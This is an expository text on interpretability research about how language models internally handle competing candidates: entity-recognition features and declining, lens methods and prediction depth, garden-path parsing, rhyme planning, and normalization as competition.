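In *Do I Know This Entity?*, an earlier study, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found related features in Google's open Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active at the end of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse.

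The best of these features were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of entity. One responds to "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and a made-up film, "20 Angry Men". Similar features also exist in Llama 3.1 8B.

When researchers added the unknown-entity feature's direction to the stream in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing the model's ability to write in that direction made it decline far less often. Adding the known-entity direction reduced declining only slightly, though in one case it led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama. As in Claude, the researchers needed large changes, about twice the length of the stream vector.

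The features came from the base model, before the fine-tuning that teaches a chat model to decline. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning repurposed an existing signal. A base model might already benefit from distinguishing known from unknown names, since the distinction indicates whether it has stored facts to retrieve.

The unknown-entity feature also weakens recall in Gemma. Later attention heads normally carry facts from the entity's name to the last position, and this feature makes them attend less to the name. In Claude, recognizing an entity weakens the tendency to decline. If both effects occurred in one model, they would come close to mutual inhibition between answering and declining, but the evidence for each comes from a different model.

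### How a misfire produces a confident false answer

A model can recognise a name but lack the facts to answer a question about it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, it replied that it couldn't name one with confidence.

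Some of the known-entity and known-answer features that had been active for Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. They inhibited the "can't answer" features even though the model didn't have a suitable paper ready. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this goes wrong. Let the default push towards declining be 5, and let recognition subtract from it:

push to decline = max(0, 5 − recognition)

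| Question | Recognition | Push to decline | Best available answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| A paper by Josh Batson | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The best available paper has equally weak support in the last two rows. The model declines in Batson's case but answers in Karpathy's, because recognising Karpathy has removed most of the push to decline, and it gives a plausible title from his field. The reply sounds confident because only the push to decline could have marked the title as a guess, and it has already been outweighed.

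If this explanation is right, reactivating the "can't answer" features should prevent the mistake. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly inhibited the recognition features in the Karpathy prompt, the "can't answer" features grew stronger and the model eventually declined. In the Batson prompt, the more strongly they activated the known-answer features, the larger the effect was.

### Gating and competition

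Engineers call this arrangement gating, because one signal controls whether another gets through. It combines two of the simpler kinds of competition. First, the known-entity features subtract from the "can't answer" features, much as component C subtracted from "Italy", but inside the network instead of at a logit. Then the apology and the name of a sport compete at the final readout.

The inhibition runs from recognition to declining, not between the two possible replies, so "Basketball" doesn't have to suppress the apology itself. In the Batkin prompt, the features that push towards naming a sport are active even while the model apologises, so it can decline without shutting them down.

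Whether the model answers or declines depends on the setting, because the chat format makes declining the default, and that default was missing when the model guessed pickleball. But answering and declining conflict in meaning, so their competition is not evidence about limited capacity. The effect in the Batson prompt also grew steadily with the strength of the intervention, with no sign of ignition.

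Gating could still affect access to a fact. If Gemma's unknown-entity feature stops later heads from reading "LeBron James", the facts stored at his name won't reach the last position, even for a comparison with another player. They would remain at the name, though, where heads working at other positions might still read them. A researcher could test this by adding the feature's direction, asking what sport he plays, how old he is and whether he is taller than another player, and checking whether all three answers fail.

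## When a prediction becomes fixed across the layers

In GPT-2 Small, the false answer "Google" pulls ahead of "Apple" after the fifth layer and stays ahead. In other cases, a candidate leads for several layers but still loses. The table gives invented ranks for three candidates to follow "The Colosseum is in" in a six-layer model. Rank 1 is the word a lens scores highest.

| After layer | "the" | "Italy" | "Rome" |
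|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 700 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 30 | 85 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 15 | 2 | 1 |

"Italy" leads after layers 3 and 4, but the model outputs "Rome". Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, define the prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top-ranked word stops changing, which is 5 here. A high prediction depth looks like late commitment, but that phrase can mean three different things:

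- "Rome" becomes readable late, because the lens doesn't rank it first until layer 5.
- The model computes "Rome" late, so the stream doesn't contain the answer before then.
- "Italy" stops mattering late, so a change in its strength after layer 4 could still change the result.

A lens alone supports only the first claim, because it decodes the residual stream without changing it. The same ranks could appear if the prediction was already fixed as "Rome" by layer 3 in a form the lens couldn't decode, or if no later component ever responded to "Italy".

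### Three lenses and what they assume

Each lens takes the stream at some layer, *h*, and applies the model's own rescaling step and unembedding, *U*. The lenses differ in what they do to *h* first:

logit lens = *U* · norm(*h*)

tuned lens = *U* · norm(*A* · *h* + *b*)

Jacobian lens = *U* · norm(*J* · *h*)

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents words along the same directions as the last layer. It also leaves out what later layers add, even the part they add for every text. Belrose and colleagues found that it can be badly biased as a result. In GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, the lens's average word probabilities diverged from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, a small and a large Pythia model differ by less than 0.01 bits. In two other open models, BLOOM and a small version of OPT, the lens's top prediction was often the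 word that the model had just read.

The tuned lens uses a matrix *A* and a constant vector *b* for each layer, trained so that its readings match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. The constant approximates the average contribution of later layers, much as mean ablation does, and the matrix converts that layer's directions into those of the last layer.

The readings come much closer to the final output, but a trained lens might rely on information that the model does not use. Belrose and colleagues therefore identified the directions the lens relied on most at layer 18 of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, then removed each one from the model's stream. Directions that had a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

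The tuned lens can still show an answer before the model has computed it. Suppose a layer represents the Colosseum and a request for a city, but the model hasn't yet retrieved the city. Because the lens is trained only to match the model's final output, its training could produce a matrix that maps this combination straight to "Rome".

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Instead of fitting the final output, it measures how small changes in the stream affect it. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Each entry here gives the change in one number of the final stream when one number of the stream at an earlier layer changes slightly. The researchers averaged these tables over a thousand prompts, over positions *t* in each prompt, and over the current and all later positions *t′*:

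*J* = average of ∂(final stream at *t′*) / ∂(stream at this layer at *t*), for *t′* ≥ *t*

A word therefore scores highly if, in an average context, the current activation would make the model more likely to produce that word now or later. The lens relies on an average linear effect being a fair approximation of nonlinear layers. It covers only single-token words, though the paper describes extensions to longer phrases.

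Multiplying *U* by *J* gives one direction per token at each layer, called a J-lens vector. The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so an unlimited mixture of these vectors could reproduce almost any activation. The paper therefore defines the J-space as only the activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce when added with no negative weights.

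If *J* left the stream unchanged, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens. The two agree closely in the last several layers but diverge in earlier ones, where the J-lens gives interpretable words and the logit lens doesn't. The researchers found the tuned lens less useful than either for following intermediate steps, because it tends to "skip ahead" to the output.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. The J-lens gave "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers the next token of the copied sentence. A tuned lens is trained to predict that token from every layer, so it isn't rewarded for showing "nine" or "seven".

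### When a late answer is only a change of coordinates

When the middle layers use different coordinates from the unembedding, the logit lens can make a prediction appear to become fixed later than it does, and can even show a competitor that isn't there. Suppose the unembedding direction is (1, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 1) for "Italy". The middle layers use the opposite convention, so they store a firm decision for "Rome" as (0, 4), and the last layer swaps the two numbers. The logit lens gives "Italy" a score of 4 and "Rome" a score of 0 until the final layer, when "Rome" wins, although the two never competed. A tuned lens could learn the swap and show "Rome" in the middle layers too.

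Something like this may happen when a model works in a language other than English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 2 models simple tasks such as translating the French "fleur" into Chinese. In the 80-layer, 70-billion-parameter version, the logit lens showed almost nothing in the first 40 layers. The English "flower" led from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word led in the last ten. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because its training on the Chinese output would have hidden the English stage.

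Wendler and colleagues favor the explanation that the middle layers represent the concept of a flower rather than a word, although the model appears to answer in English first and then translate. In their account, the concept lies closer to the English word because English made up about 90% of the training text. On their measure, the stream lines up with the output words only about 20% as well as a typical output word does, until layer 70, when the figure starts rising to 30%. The lens therefore misses most of the stream, and the instruction to answer in Chinese could be stored in the part it misses long before a Chinese word appears.

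"Flower" and its Chinese equivalent may be two readings of one concept rather than competing answers. To find the layer at which the output language is fixed, a researcher could save the stream from a run that translates "fleur" into German and patch it into the Chinese run, one layer at a time. If patching at layer 50 or later turns the output German, the target language was already in the stream at layer 50, even though the lens showed English for another 20 layers.

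### Early guesses and collected options

In early layers, the top prediction under a lens is often a very common word, like "the" in the table. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the top prediction after the first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, but these tokens made up only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced roughly 80% of these early predictions. Gupta and colleagues describe this as guessing and then refining.

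However, the guess could come from the lens rather than the model. If a layer contained no information about the text, the tuned lens would do best by predicting each word at its usual frequency. Gupta and colleagues tested for one version of this bias by training a lens in which they updated the most common token a thousand times less often, and that token still dominated the early layers' predictions. They conclude that the early stream contains little beyond word frequencies. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean that later layers read "the" as a candidate and suppress it.

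How early the final word appears depends on what kind of word it is. In the same Pythia model, which has 32 layers, words such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. When the answer to a factual question was three tokens long, as "New York City" can be, the first token appeared around layer 27, the second around 20 and the third around 12. The later tokens are easier to predict once "New" is in the text. Belrose and colleagues found that, in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the questions with the greatest prediction depth also tended to take the model longest to learn in training.

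Gupta and colleagues also found that models answer multiple-choice questions in two steps. By about the middle layers, the valid options (A, B, C and D) are the highest-ranked predictions. The later layers then reorder them, and the top-ranked option often changes several times.

They tested this without a lens. They saved the residual stream at the last position while the model classified a text as positive or negative, then patched it into the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters. When they patched a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The change came at about the layer where the tuned lens showed that the options had filled the top ranks.

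This is good evidence that the model fixes its set of options midway, but it doesn't show when the model chooses between A and B. To test that, one would patch between two multiple-choice questions with different answers. Even if the output followed the patch from layer 15, the model might not have computed the answer by then. Patching the whole residual stream shows when it contains enough information to determine the answer, but later layers may still have to compute the answer from that information.

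### Correct answers that later layers overturn

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for cases where a model has the right answer midway through its layers and then loses it. They gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task before each question. The labels were correct in some prompts, while in others every label was wrong in a consistent way, for instance with all the sports labelled as animals.

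In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the logit lens showed about the same accuracy up to layer 13 whether the examples in the prompt were correct or wrong. After that, accuracy kept improving with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets when the researchers zeroed different parts of the model after layer 16.

| Parts zeroed after layer 16 | Wrong examples | Correct examples |
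|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| All | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention heads only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| MLP layers only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Stopping at layer 16 recovers a little over a third of the accuracy lost to the wrong examples. But zeroing all later layers is equivalent to reading layer 16 with the logit lens, so this row shows only that the right answer was more readable there. The third row is more informative because the MLP layers still run. It shows that the late attention heads are mainly responsible for overturning the right answer.

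Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to heads that attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their wrong labels. Removing five of these heads shrank the gap between prompts with correct and incorrect labels by 39% on average and barely affected accuracy with correct examples. These heads act like the ones that copy a statement from the context when it conflicts with the model's memory, except that they copy a pattern of labels.

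The effect of stopping early was smaller in other models. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the late layers raised accuracy from 42% to 45%, and in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX from 45% to 46%, which is within the margin of error. However, the pattern isn't limited to one lens. Belrose and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with the tuned lens in three models where the logit lens doesn't work, with accuracy peaking a little before the halfway point and dropping to chance by the end.

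In GPT-J, later heads can still replace the answer that leads at layer 16. It is less clear whether those heads respond to the answer they replace. They may just add the wrong label to the residual stream regardless of what is already there.

### Testing when a rival stops mattering

No layer fixes the prediction permanently, because the residual stream is a sum. Even after the last layer, a large enough increase in "Italy" would change the answer. It is therefore more useful to test whether later layers still respond to "Italy" at its normal strength.

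In the Colosseum example, a researcher could remove the "Italy" direction from the stream after layer 3, 4 or 5 in separate runs, and record the final logit of "Rome" each time. Suppose this logit is normally 8, rises to 9 when "Italy" is removed after layer 3, and stays at 8 when it is removed after layer 4 or 5. "Italy" would then have lowered the logit of "Rome" through its effect on layer 4, but not through later layers. At the final readout, the model would still compare the two logits, but the "Italy" logit would not change the "Rome" logit.

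The directions for "Rome" and "Italy" overlap, so the researcher must remove only the part of "Italy" that doesn't also point towards "Rome". As in the test with "Apple" and "Google", the researcher also needs a control for the final rescaling, such as removing an equally large component in an unrelated direction. The researcher can use a lens to choose the direction to remove, but a poor choice in the early layers could leave most of "Italy" in place and make it seem harmless.

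### What the second half of the network adds

Researchers have also removed whole layers to see where a prediction takes shape. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Interfering with the first layer severely damaged performance, but the models usually kept 72–95% of their accuracy after other interventions. A prediction rarely depends on any single middle layer, although self-repair could hide the importance of some layers.

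Lad and colleagues propose that a model works in four stages:

1. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Up to about the midpoint, the model builds features of the text, and the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction.
3. From about the midpoint, neurons that raise groups of words turn those features into predictions. They are most common about 85% of the way through.
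4. In the last layers, suppression neurons outnumber them and may clear away features that the model no longer needs.

The last stage doesn't always settle the competition between candidates. In some Pythia models, the probabilities spread over more words again near the end, so the suppression neurons seem to reduce confidence in the leading candidate as well as weaken its rivals. Lad and colleagues stress that the stages overlap and are averages over many words. The boundary between the second and third stages is partly based on the logit lens, so it may lie earlier than it appears if the middle layers use different coordinates from the final layer.

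A second method gives a similar boundary without depending on the lens. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems, skipped one layer at a time, and measured how much every later layer's output changed. The later outputs changed a lot when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and much less when it was in the second half, but the prediction of the current word changed by about as much in both cases. The late layers evidently make largely independent adjustments to the same prediction.

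Csordás and colleagues then skipped a layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Layers in the second half of the network had hardly any effect there, apart from a few at the very top. If this holds for other kinds of text, a component in the second half that lowers a word's logit mainly affects the next word.

They also replaced the residual stream at individual words of the prompt with an uninformative average. In an arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, doing this in the first half of the network damaged the answer, while doing it in the second half made little difference. By the midpoint, the model had already moved the information it needed from those words to later positions, though it had not necessarily finished the calculation.

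### The switch to the next word

The J-lens suggests even later commitment. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports how often the lens's top readings include the word that Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicts next. Agreement is close to zero in the early layers, rises slowly from about 38% to about 92% of the way through the model, and then jumps in the last few layers.

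The paper uses these two points to divide the layers into sensory, workspace and motor layers, in that order, by analogy with the brain's control of movement. In the motor layers, the J-lens vectors drive the next word, whereas in the workspace layers they more often represent topics or intermediate results that may never appear in the model's output.

The model may determine its next word before the last few layers, even if the J-lens doesn't rank that word highly until then. The J-lens picks up anything the model might say now or later, so a topic that matters for the whole paragraph can outrank a comma that comes next. Averaging over later positions can't be the whole explanation, though, because the researchers got qualitatively similar results when they counted only the current position.

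A better reason for caution is that a J-lens reading can miss much of the information behind a prediction. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a band of middle layers, most next-word predictions in ordinary text stayed the same. The information behind those predictions must therefore have reached the output largely through other directions. The researchers also note that the boundaries could partly be artefacts of the lens, especially in the first third of the network, where an empty reading may mean only that the lens fails.

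In one experiment, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top J-lens word was "orange" for a range of layers, then switched in the last few layers to "edly", the next piece of the word. The model therefore output "edly", but "orange" had already been in the residual stream for many layers, where other components could use it. Competition that kept "orange" from those components would have to happen earlier, before or within the workspace layers.

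## Keeping several readings of an ambiguous input

"Orange" and the rest of "crookedly" could share the residual stream because only one of them had to be the next word. Two readings of the same phrase compete more directly. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, which makes the bill what the politician signed, or with "was", which makes "the bill" the subject of the main clause, as in "After the politician signed, the bill was published". Most people settle on the first reading and stumble if the next word is "was". Linguists call the version with "was" a garden path sentence because its beginning suggests a structure that it turns out not to have.

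### Serial and parallel parsing

A serial parser keeps one structure at a time. At "bill" it commits to the object reading, and when "was" arrives it must either repair that structure or analyse the words afresh. A parallel parser keeps both structures, each weighted by its probability, and "was" only shifts the weight from one to the other. Psycholinguists have argued for decades about which kind of parser people have, as Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) recount in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*

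A transformer can't go back the way a serial parser does. It computes the residual stream at "bill" only from the words up to that point, so no later word can change it. If "was" rules out the object reading, later positions can ignore what the model stored at "bill" or compute something new.

### Two continuations need not mean two readings

Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so non-zero values for the comma and "was" don't by themselves show that the model keeps both readings. Even large values could come from a model that doesn't represent sentence structure and only tracks which tokens tend to follow "bill". The model could also represent "the bill" as a noun phrase without assigning it a role until the next word, in which case it would hold neither reading.

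Whole completions are more informative than single words. In *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, Aina and Linzen (2021) sampled 100 completions of each prompt from GPT-2 Small and from an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, and used an automatic parser to determine which reading each completion implied. Prompts such as "The employees understood the contract", which could continue with "very well" (the object reading) or "would be changed" (the subject reading), often led to a mixture, usually with more object readings. After prompts such as "Even though the band left the party", 3% of GPT-2's completions and 4% of the LSTM's took the subject reading. With a comma after the verb, nearly all completions took the subject reading.

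The mixture of outputs can't come from the model parsing the prompt differently on different runs, because the only random step is sampling the next word. But an undecided state would produce the same mixture as a state that contains both readings, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model.

### Features for both readings

Hanna and Mueller (2024) did this in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, using 72 garden path sentences of three kinds and two open models, Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b. They wrote two unambiguous versions of each sentence by changing the verb. "Rejected" needs an object, so it forces the object reading, while "arrived" can't take one, so it rules that reading out. Both models' probabilities shifted in the right direction. Hanna and Mueller then dropped one of the three kinds, which included sentences like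 "The woman brought the mail", because both test words had low probability after it. That left 48 sentences, half like the one about the politician and half like "The guitarist knew the song", which can continue with a full stop or with "was too long".

They extracted features with sparse autoencoders and estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the balance between the two continuations. They kept the features with the largest effects and labelled them by hand. Most features in the early layers respond to one particular word. Features in later layers include detectors for objects, subjects and the ends of subordinate clauses, which a model would need to tell the two readings apart.

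In Pythia, features for both the object and subject readings were active on the ambiguous sentences. Their average activations were between 0.27 and 0.41, and on average more than half of the features for each reading were active. At least some individual sentences must have activated both sets, because if every sentence had activated only one, the two average shares could add up to at most 100%.

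The features also influence the output. At "bill", Hanna and Mueller turned the subject detectors up and the object detectors off, and made the end-of-clause detectors respond at "signed" instead of "bill". Pythia's preference flipped from the comma to "was". The opposite change flipped its preference in the guitarist sentences from "was" to the full stop. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result held on a larger set of 15,900 sentences. The result was less clear-cut in Gemma, where the intervention on the guitarist sentences cut the probability of "was" to one in a billion but raised that of the full stop to only 0.4%, so most of the probability must have gone to other words.

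These interventions strengthened one reading and weakened the other at the same time, so they can't show whether strengthening one weakens the other. The experiments on "Apple" and "Google" also left this question open.

A second method gave weaker support. Hanna and Mueller trained small networks, called structural probes, to predict the grammatical relation between two words from Pythia's activations. The probes assigned moderate probability to both readings in every layer except the last, where they worked poorly. But they also assigned some probability to the excluded reading in most of the unambiguous sentences, so split probabilities may only reflect the probes' own uncertainty.

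### How much the features leave out

The weak point of the study is how little of each model's behaviour the selected features reproduce. Hanna and Mueller measured this as faithfulness, averaged over sentences:

faithfulness = (selected features − no features) / (full model − no features)

Each term is the difference in logits between the two continuations. "No features" means all features are set to zero; in the other cases, the model's earliest layers are left intact. A score of 1 means the selected features reproduce the full model's preference. If the full model's difference is 2 logits above the no-features baseline, a score of 0.20 corresponds to 0.4 logits above it and a score of 3.48 to about 7.

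| | "The politician signed the bill" type | "The guitarist knew the song" type |
|---|---|---|
| Reading that both models prefer | Object | Subject |
| Pythia-70m: features selected | 65 | 155 |
| Pythia-70m: faithfulness | 3.48 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b: features selected | 182 | 179 |
| Gemma-2-2b: faithfulness | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The score of 3.48 probably means the selection misses many features that favour the object reading. A score close to 1 required many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

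The finding that both sets of features are active and affect the output still holds. But the missing features could include the ones that weigh the readings against each other, so the study provides little evidence about how a model settles on one. Hanna and Mueller leave open whether the models represent the two readings as mutually exclusive.

Whether a reading is found may also depend on the tool. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, examined Gemma-2-2b on sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb and old people are the crew. Grouping the words by the similarity of their sparse autoencoder features produced the misleading reading, in which "old" describes a man. The paper's own method, which separates what the context predicts from what each word adds, recovered the correct reading from the same model's activations. A sparse autoencoder can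 evidently miss a reading that is present in the activations, so failing to find a reading with one is weaker evidence than finding it.

### Does a reading reach any other process?

One of those failures is relevant to global access. People who have read "The boy fed the chicken smiled" often say that the boy fed the chicken, although the sentence means that someone fed him. The rejected reading is still available when they answer a question. Hanna and Mueller asked the models similar yes-or-no questions after complete garden path sentences. Pythia tended to give the same answer to every question, so they continued with Gemma, which answered correctly 83% of the time on the guitarist type and 71% on the politician type.

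The subject and object features that had shaped Gemma's prediction hardly affected its answer, which suggests that it didn't repair its first reading. The features important for the two tasks overlapped by 0% for one type of sentence and 0.2% for the other, and turning the subject and object features up or down barely changed Gemma's accuracy. Gemma didn't seem to reanalyse the sentence either, because no new syntactic features were important for the answer. Many of the influential features favoured "Yes" or "No", and some of them normally respond to phrases such as "Of course".

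Both readings appear to have had only a local effect. They influenced the next word but not the answers to the questions, whichever reading the sentence ended up supporting. Gemma's low faithfulness scores weaken this result, since features outside the selection could have carried the reading to the question. The questions also came after the sentence had ruled out one of the readings, so they don't test what is available while both are still possible.

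### Fewer readings and longer reading times

Garden path sentences slow readers more than language models predict, as would be expected if people can hold fewer readings than the models can. In one experiment, readers spent over 300 milliseconds longer on the three words where the ambiguity ends than on the same words in an unambiguous sentence. GPT-2's surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability, was about 4 bits higher there. Reading ordinary text slows by about 2 milliseconds per bit, so GPT-2 predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds.

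Timkey and colleagues tested this explanation in recurrent neural network grammars. These are not transformers. They build explicit parse trees as they read, so researchers can set the number of parses they keep, which isn't possible in GPT-2. The probability of the next word is an average over the parses that remain:

P(word) = sum over parses of P(parse) × P(word given parse)

Suppose the object reading has a weight of 0.9 and gives "was" a probability of 0.001, while the subject reading has a weight of 0.1 and gives "was" a probability of 0.3. The weighted average is 0.031, or about 5 bits of surprisal. If the parser drops the subject reading, the surprisal of "was" doubles to about 10 bits.

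Timkey and colleagues varied the limit from 1 parse to 1,000. Garden path effects were largest with roughly 2 to 10 parses. With only one parse, the analysis was so poor that even the unambiguous sentences became surprising. But the predicted delays stayed far below the human ones at every setting, even when the researchers removed every parse with the correct reading. They conclude that people probably do something extra, such as reanalysis, when a reading fails. The researchers imposed the limit themselves, so the study provides no evidence that language models have a limited capacity of their own.

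### Rival rhymes, words and tasks

Candidates can also coexist for a word that the model will only write several words later. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features affected the last word and also helped produce the earlier word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

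A planned word that shapes both the middle and the end of a line does more than raise one logit. The model could also use "habit", at least once "rabbit" was removed. It is less clear whether "habit" had any influence while "rabbit" was intact. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a test that could help. The test removes the first line of a couplet and has the model fill in the last word of the second, to see whether the rest of the second line points to the planned rhyme. If the model filled in "habit" more often than in comparable lines where it had never been a candidate, "habit" would have shaped the line as well.

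Smaller models may not plan in this way. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Alibaba's open Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. When they replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new sound up to about 40% of the time. Without intervention, the largest rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. But the words leading up to the rhyme did not fit the new sound any better than the original words did, so the rhyme mostly affected the end of the line. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that simple classifiers trained on activations at the line break predicted the coming rhyme clearly better than those trained on later positions, but only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models tested.

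In the largest Qwen-3 model studied, a planned word affected an earlier word over a short distance. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a feature for "accountant" made "an" more likely than "a". If a feature for "bookkeeper" were also active, the two features would favour different articles, and the choice of article would then help determine the noun.

Single words can also be ambiguous. In "Mary thinks that the pants suit", "suit" may be a noun or a verb, and Aina and Linzen found that their models sometimes mishandled the cues that show which it is. A prompt can also leave the task ambiguous. For example, it might alternate between translating a word into French and giving its opposite, then end with "hot". A model that gives high probability to both "chaud" and "cold" must have worked out both answers in one pass, because word frequencies would be unlikely to favor those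 two words. This would be better evidence of parallel computation than a comma and "was", but the two answers might still be combined only at the final readout.

### When coexistence counts against competition for access

None of this contradicts workspace theory, because its defenders can say that the object and subject readings are candidates that have not yet entered the workspace. The coexistence of the two readings is evidence against competition for access only if both remain available to many later processes. Even then, it would count most strongly against the version of the theory in which the workspace holds one item at a time, since a workspace that holds several items could hold both readings.

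"The guitarist knew the song" would make a good test, because sentences of this type often leave a model divided, and they produce both candidates without an artificial mixture of two words. A model capable of following instructions would get the phrase with no continuation and do three things with it in separate runs:

- continue it;
- translate it into German, which uses different verbs for knowing a song and knowing that something is true;
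- say whether the guitarist knew a song or a fact about one.

In each run, the researcher would remove the features for one reading at "song" and leave those for the other intact. If removing either reading changed all three results, both readings would have been widely available, and neither would have blocked the other. If removing the stronger reading changed the translation and the answer, while removing the weaker one changed only the continuation, the result would look like competition for access. If removing either reading changed only the continuation, the competition would be limited to the continuation.

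A weak reading will have small effects on every task, so its effects have to be compared across tasks. If a reading is equally available for continuation and translation, and it accounts for a tenth of the continuations, it should account for about a tenth of the translations. If it accounts for none of the translations, something between "song" and the translation has excluded it.

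## Normalization and softmax as forms of competition

A reading of "song" could also lose influence even if no component suppresses it. Before each layer reads the residual stream, the network divides the stream by a measure of its size. When one representation in the stream grows, the layer receives the others at lower strength. Brains seem to do something similar, which neuroscientists call divisive normalization.

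### Dividing by a pool

In divisive normalization, a neuron's response depends on its own input and on the inputs to a pool of neurons:

response of neuron *j* = γ · *D*ⱼⁿ / (σⁿ + Σₖ *D*ₖⁿ)

Here *D*ⱼ is the input that drives neuron *j*, and the sum runs over the pool, which usually includes neuron *j*. The constant γ sets the maximum response, and the exponent *n* exaggerates differences between inputs. In many versions, each neuron has its own pool of neighbours, weighted unequally. *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* describes the division as competition, because the activity of the whole population scales each unit's response.

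The constant σ makes this competition depend on how strong the inputs are. With σ = 10, *n* = 2 and γ = 1, an input of 100 gives a response of 0.99 on its own, and adding a second input of 100 reduces it to 0.50. An input of 1 gives 0.0099 on its own and 0.0098 beside a second input of 1, so weak inputs barely suppress each other.

Transformers normalize for a different reason, which is to keep training stable. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm, and Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, simplified it to RMSNorm. In a transformer, *x*ᵢ is one of the numbers in the residual stream at one token position, and *z*ᵢ is the logit of one word:

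LayerNorm: *y*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ · (*x*ᵢ − mean) / √(average of (*x*ₖ − mean)²) + *b*ᵢ

RMSNorm: *y*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ / √(average of *x*ₖ²)

softmax: *p*ᵢ = *e*^*z*ᵢ / Σₖ *e*^*z*ₖ

| | Divisive normalization | LayerNorm and RMSNorm | Output softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerator | A neuron's input, to the power *n* | One number of the stream (minus the mean in LayerNorm) | *e* to the power of one word's logit |
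| Pool | Often neighbouring neurons | All numbers of the stream at one position | All words in the vocabulary |
| Weights within the pool | Can differ, and each neuron can have its own set | Equal | Equal |
| Constant in the divisor | σ, often large enough to matter | Close to zero | None |
| Adjustment after division | γ | A learned gain *g*ᵢ for each number, plus a bias *b*ᵢ in LayerNorm | None |

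Ren, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *Normalizing the Normalizers*, wrote LayerNorm and divisive normalization, an equation from neuroscience, as one formula with different pools and constants. With *n* = 2 and σ = 0, divisive normalization gives the square of RMSNorm's output, apart from the gain. With *n* = 1, σ = 0 and *e*^*z* as the input, it gives softmax.

Without a sizeable constant σ in the denominator, the contents of a weak residual stream compete as fully as those of a strong one, because scaling the whole stream doesn't change the normalized result. Ren and colleagues found that adding such a constant to LayerNorm improved image classifiers and recurrent language models, but their work predates transformers.

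LayerNorm operates on the individual numbers in the residual stream, whereas "Rome" is a direction that involves many of them, so LayerNorm doesn't compare "Rome" with "Italy". It rescales everything at one position together and ignores all other positions, so a city that the model represents at one word can't weaken a composer at another word through LayerNorm.

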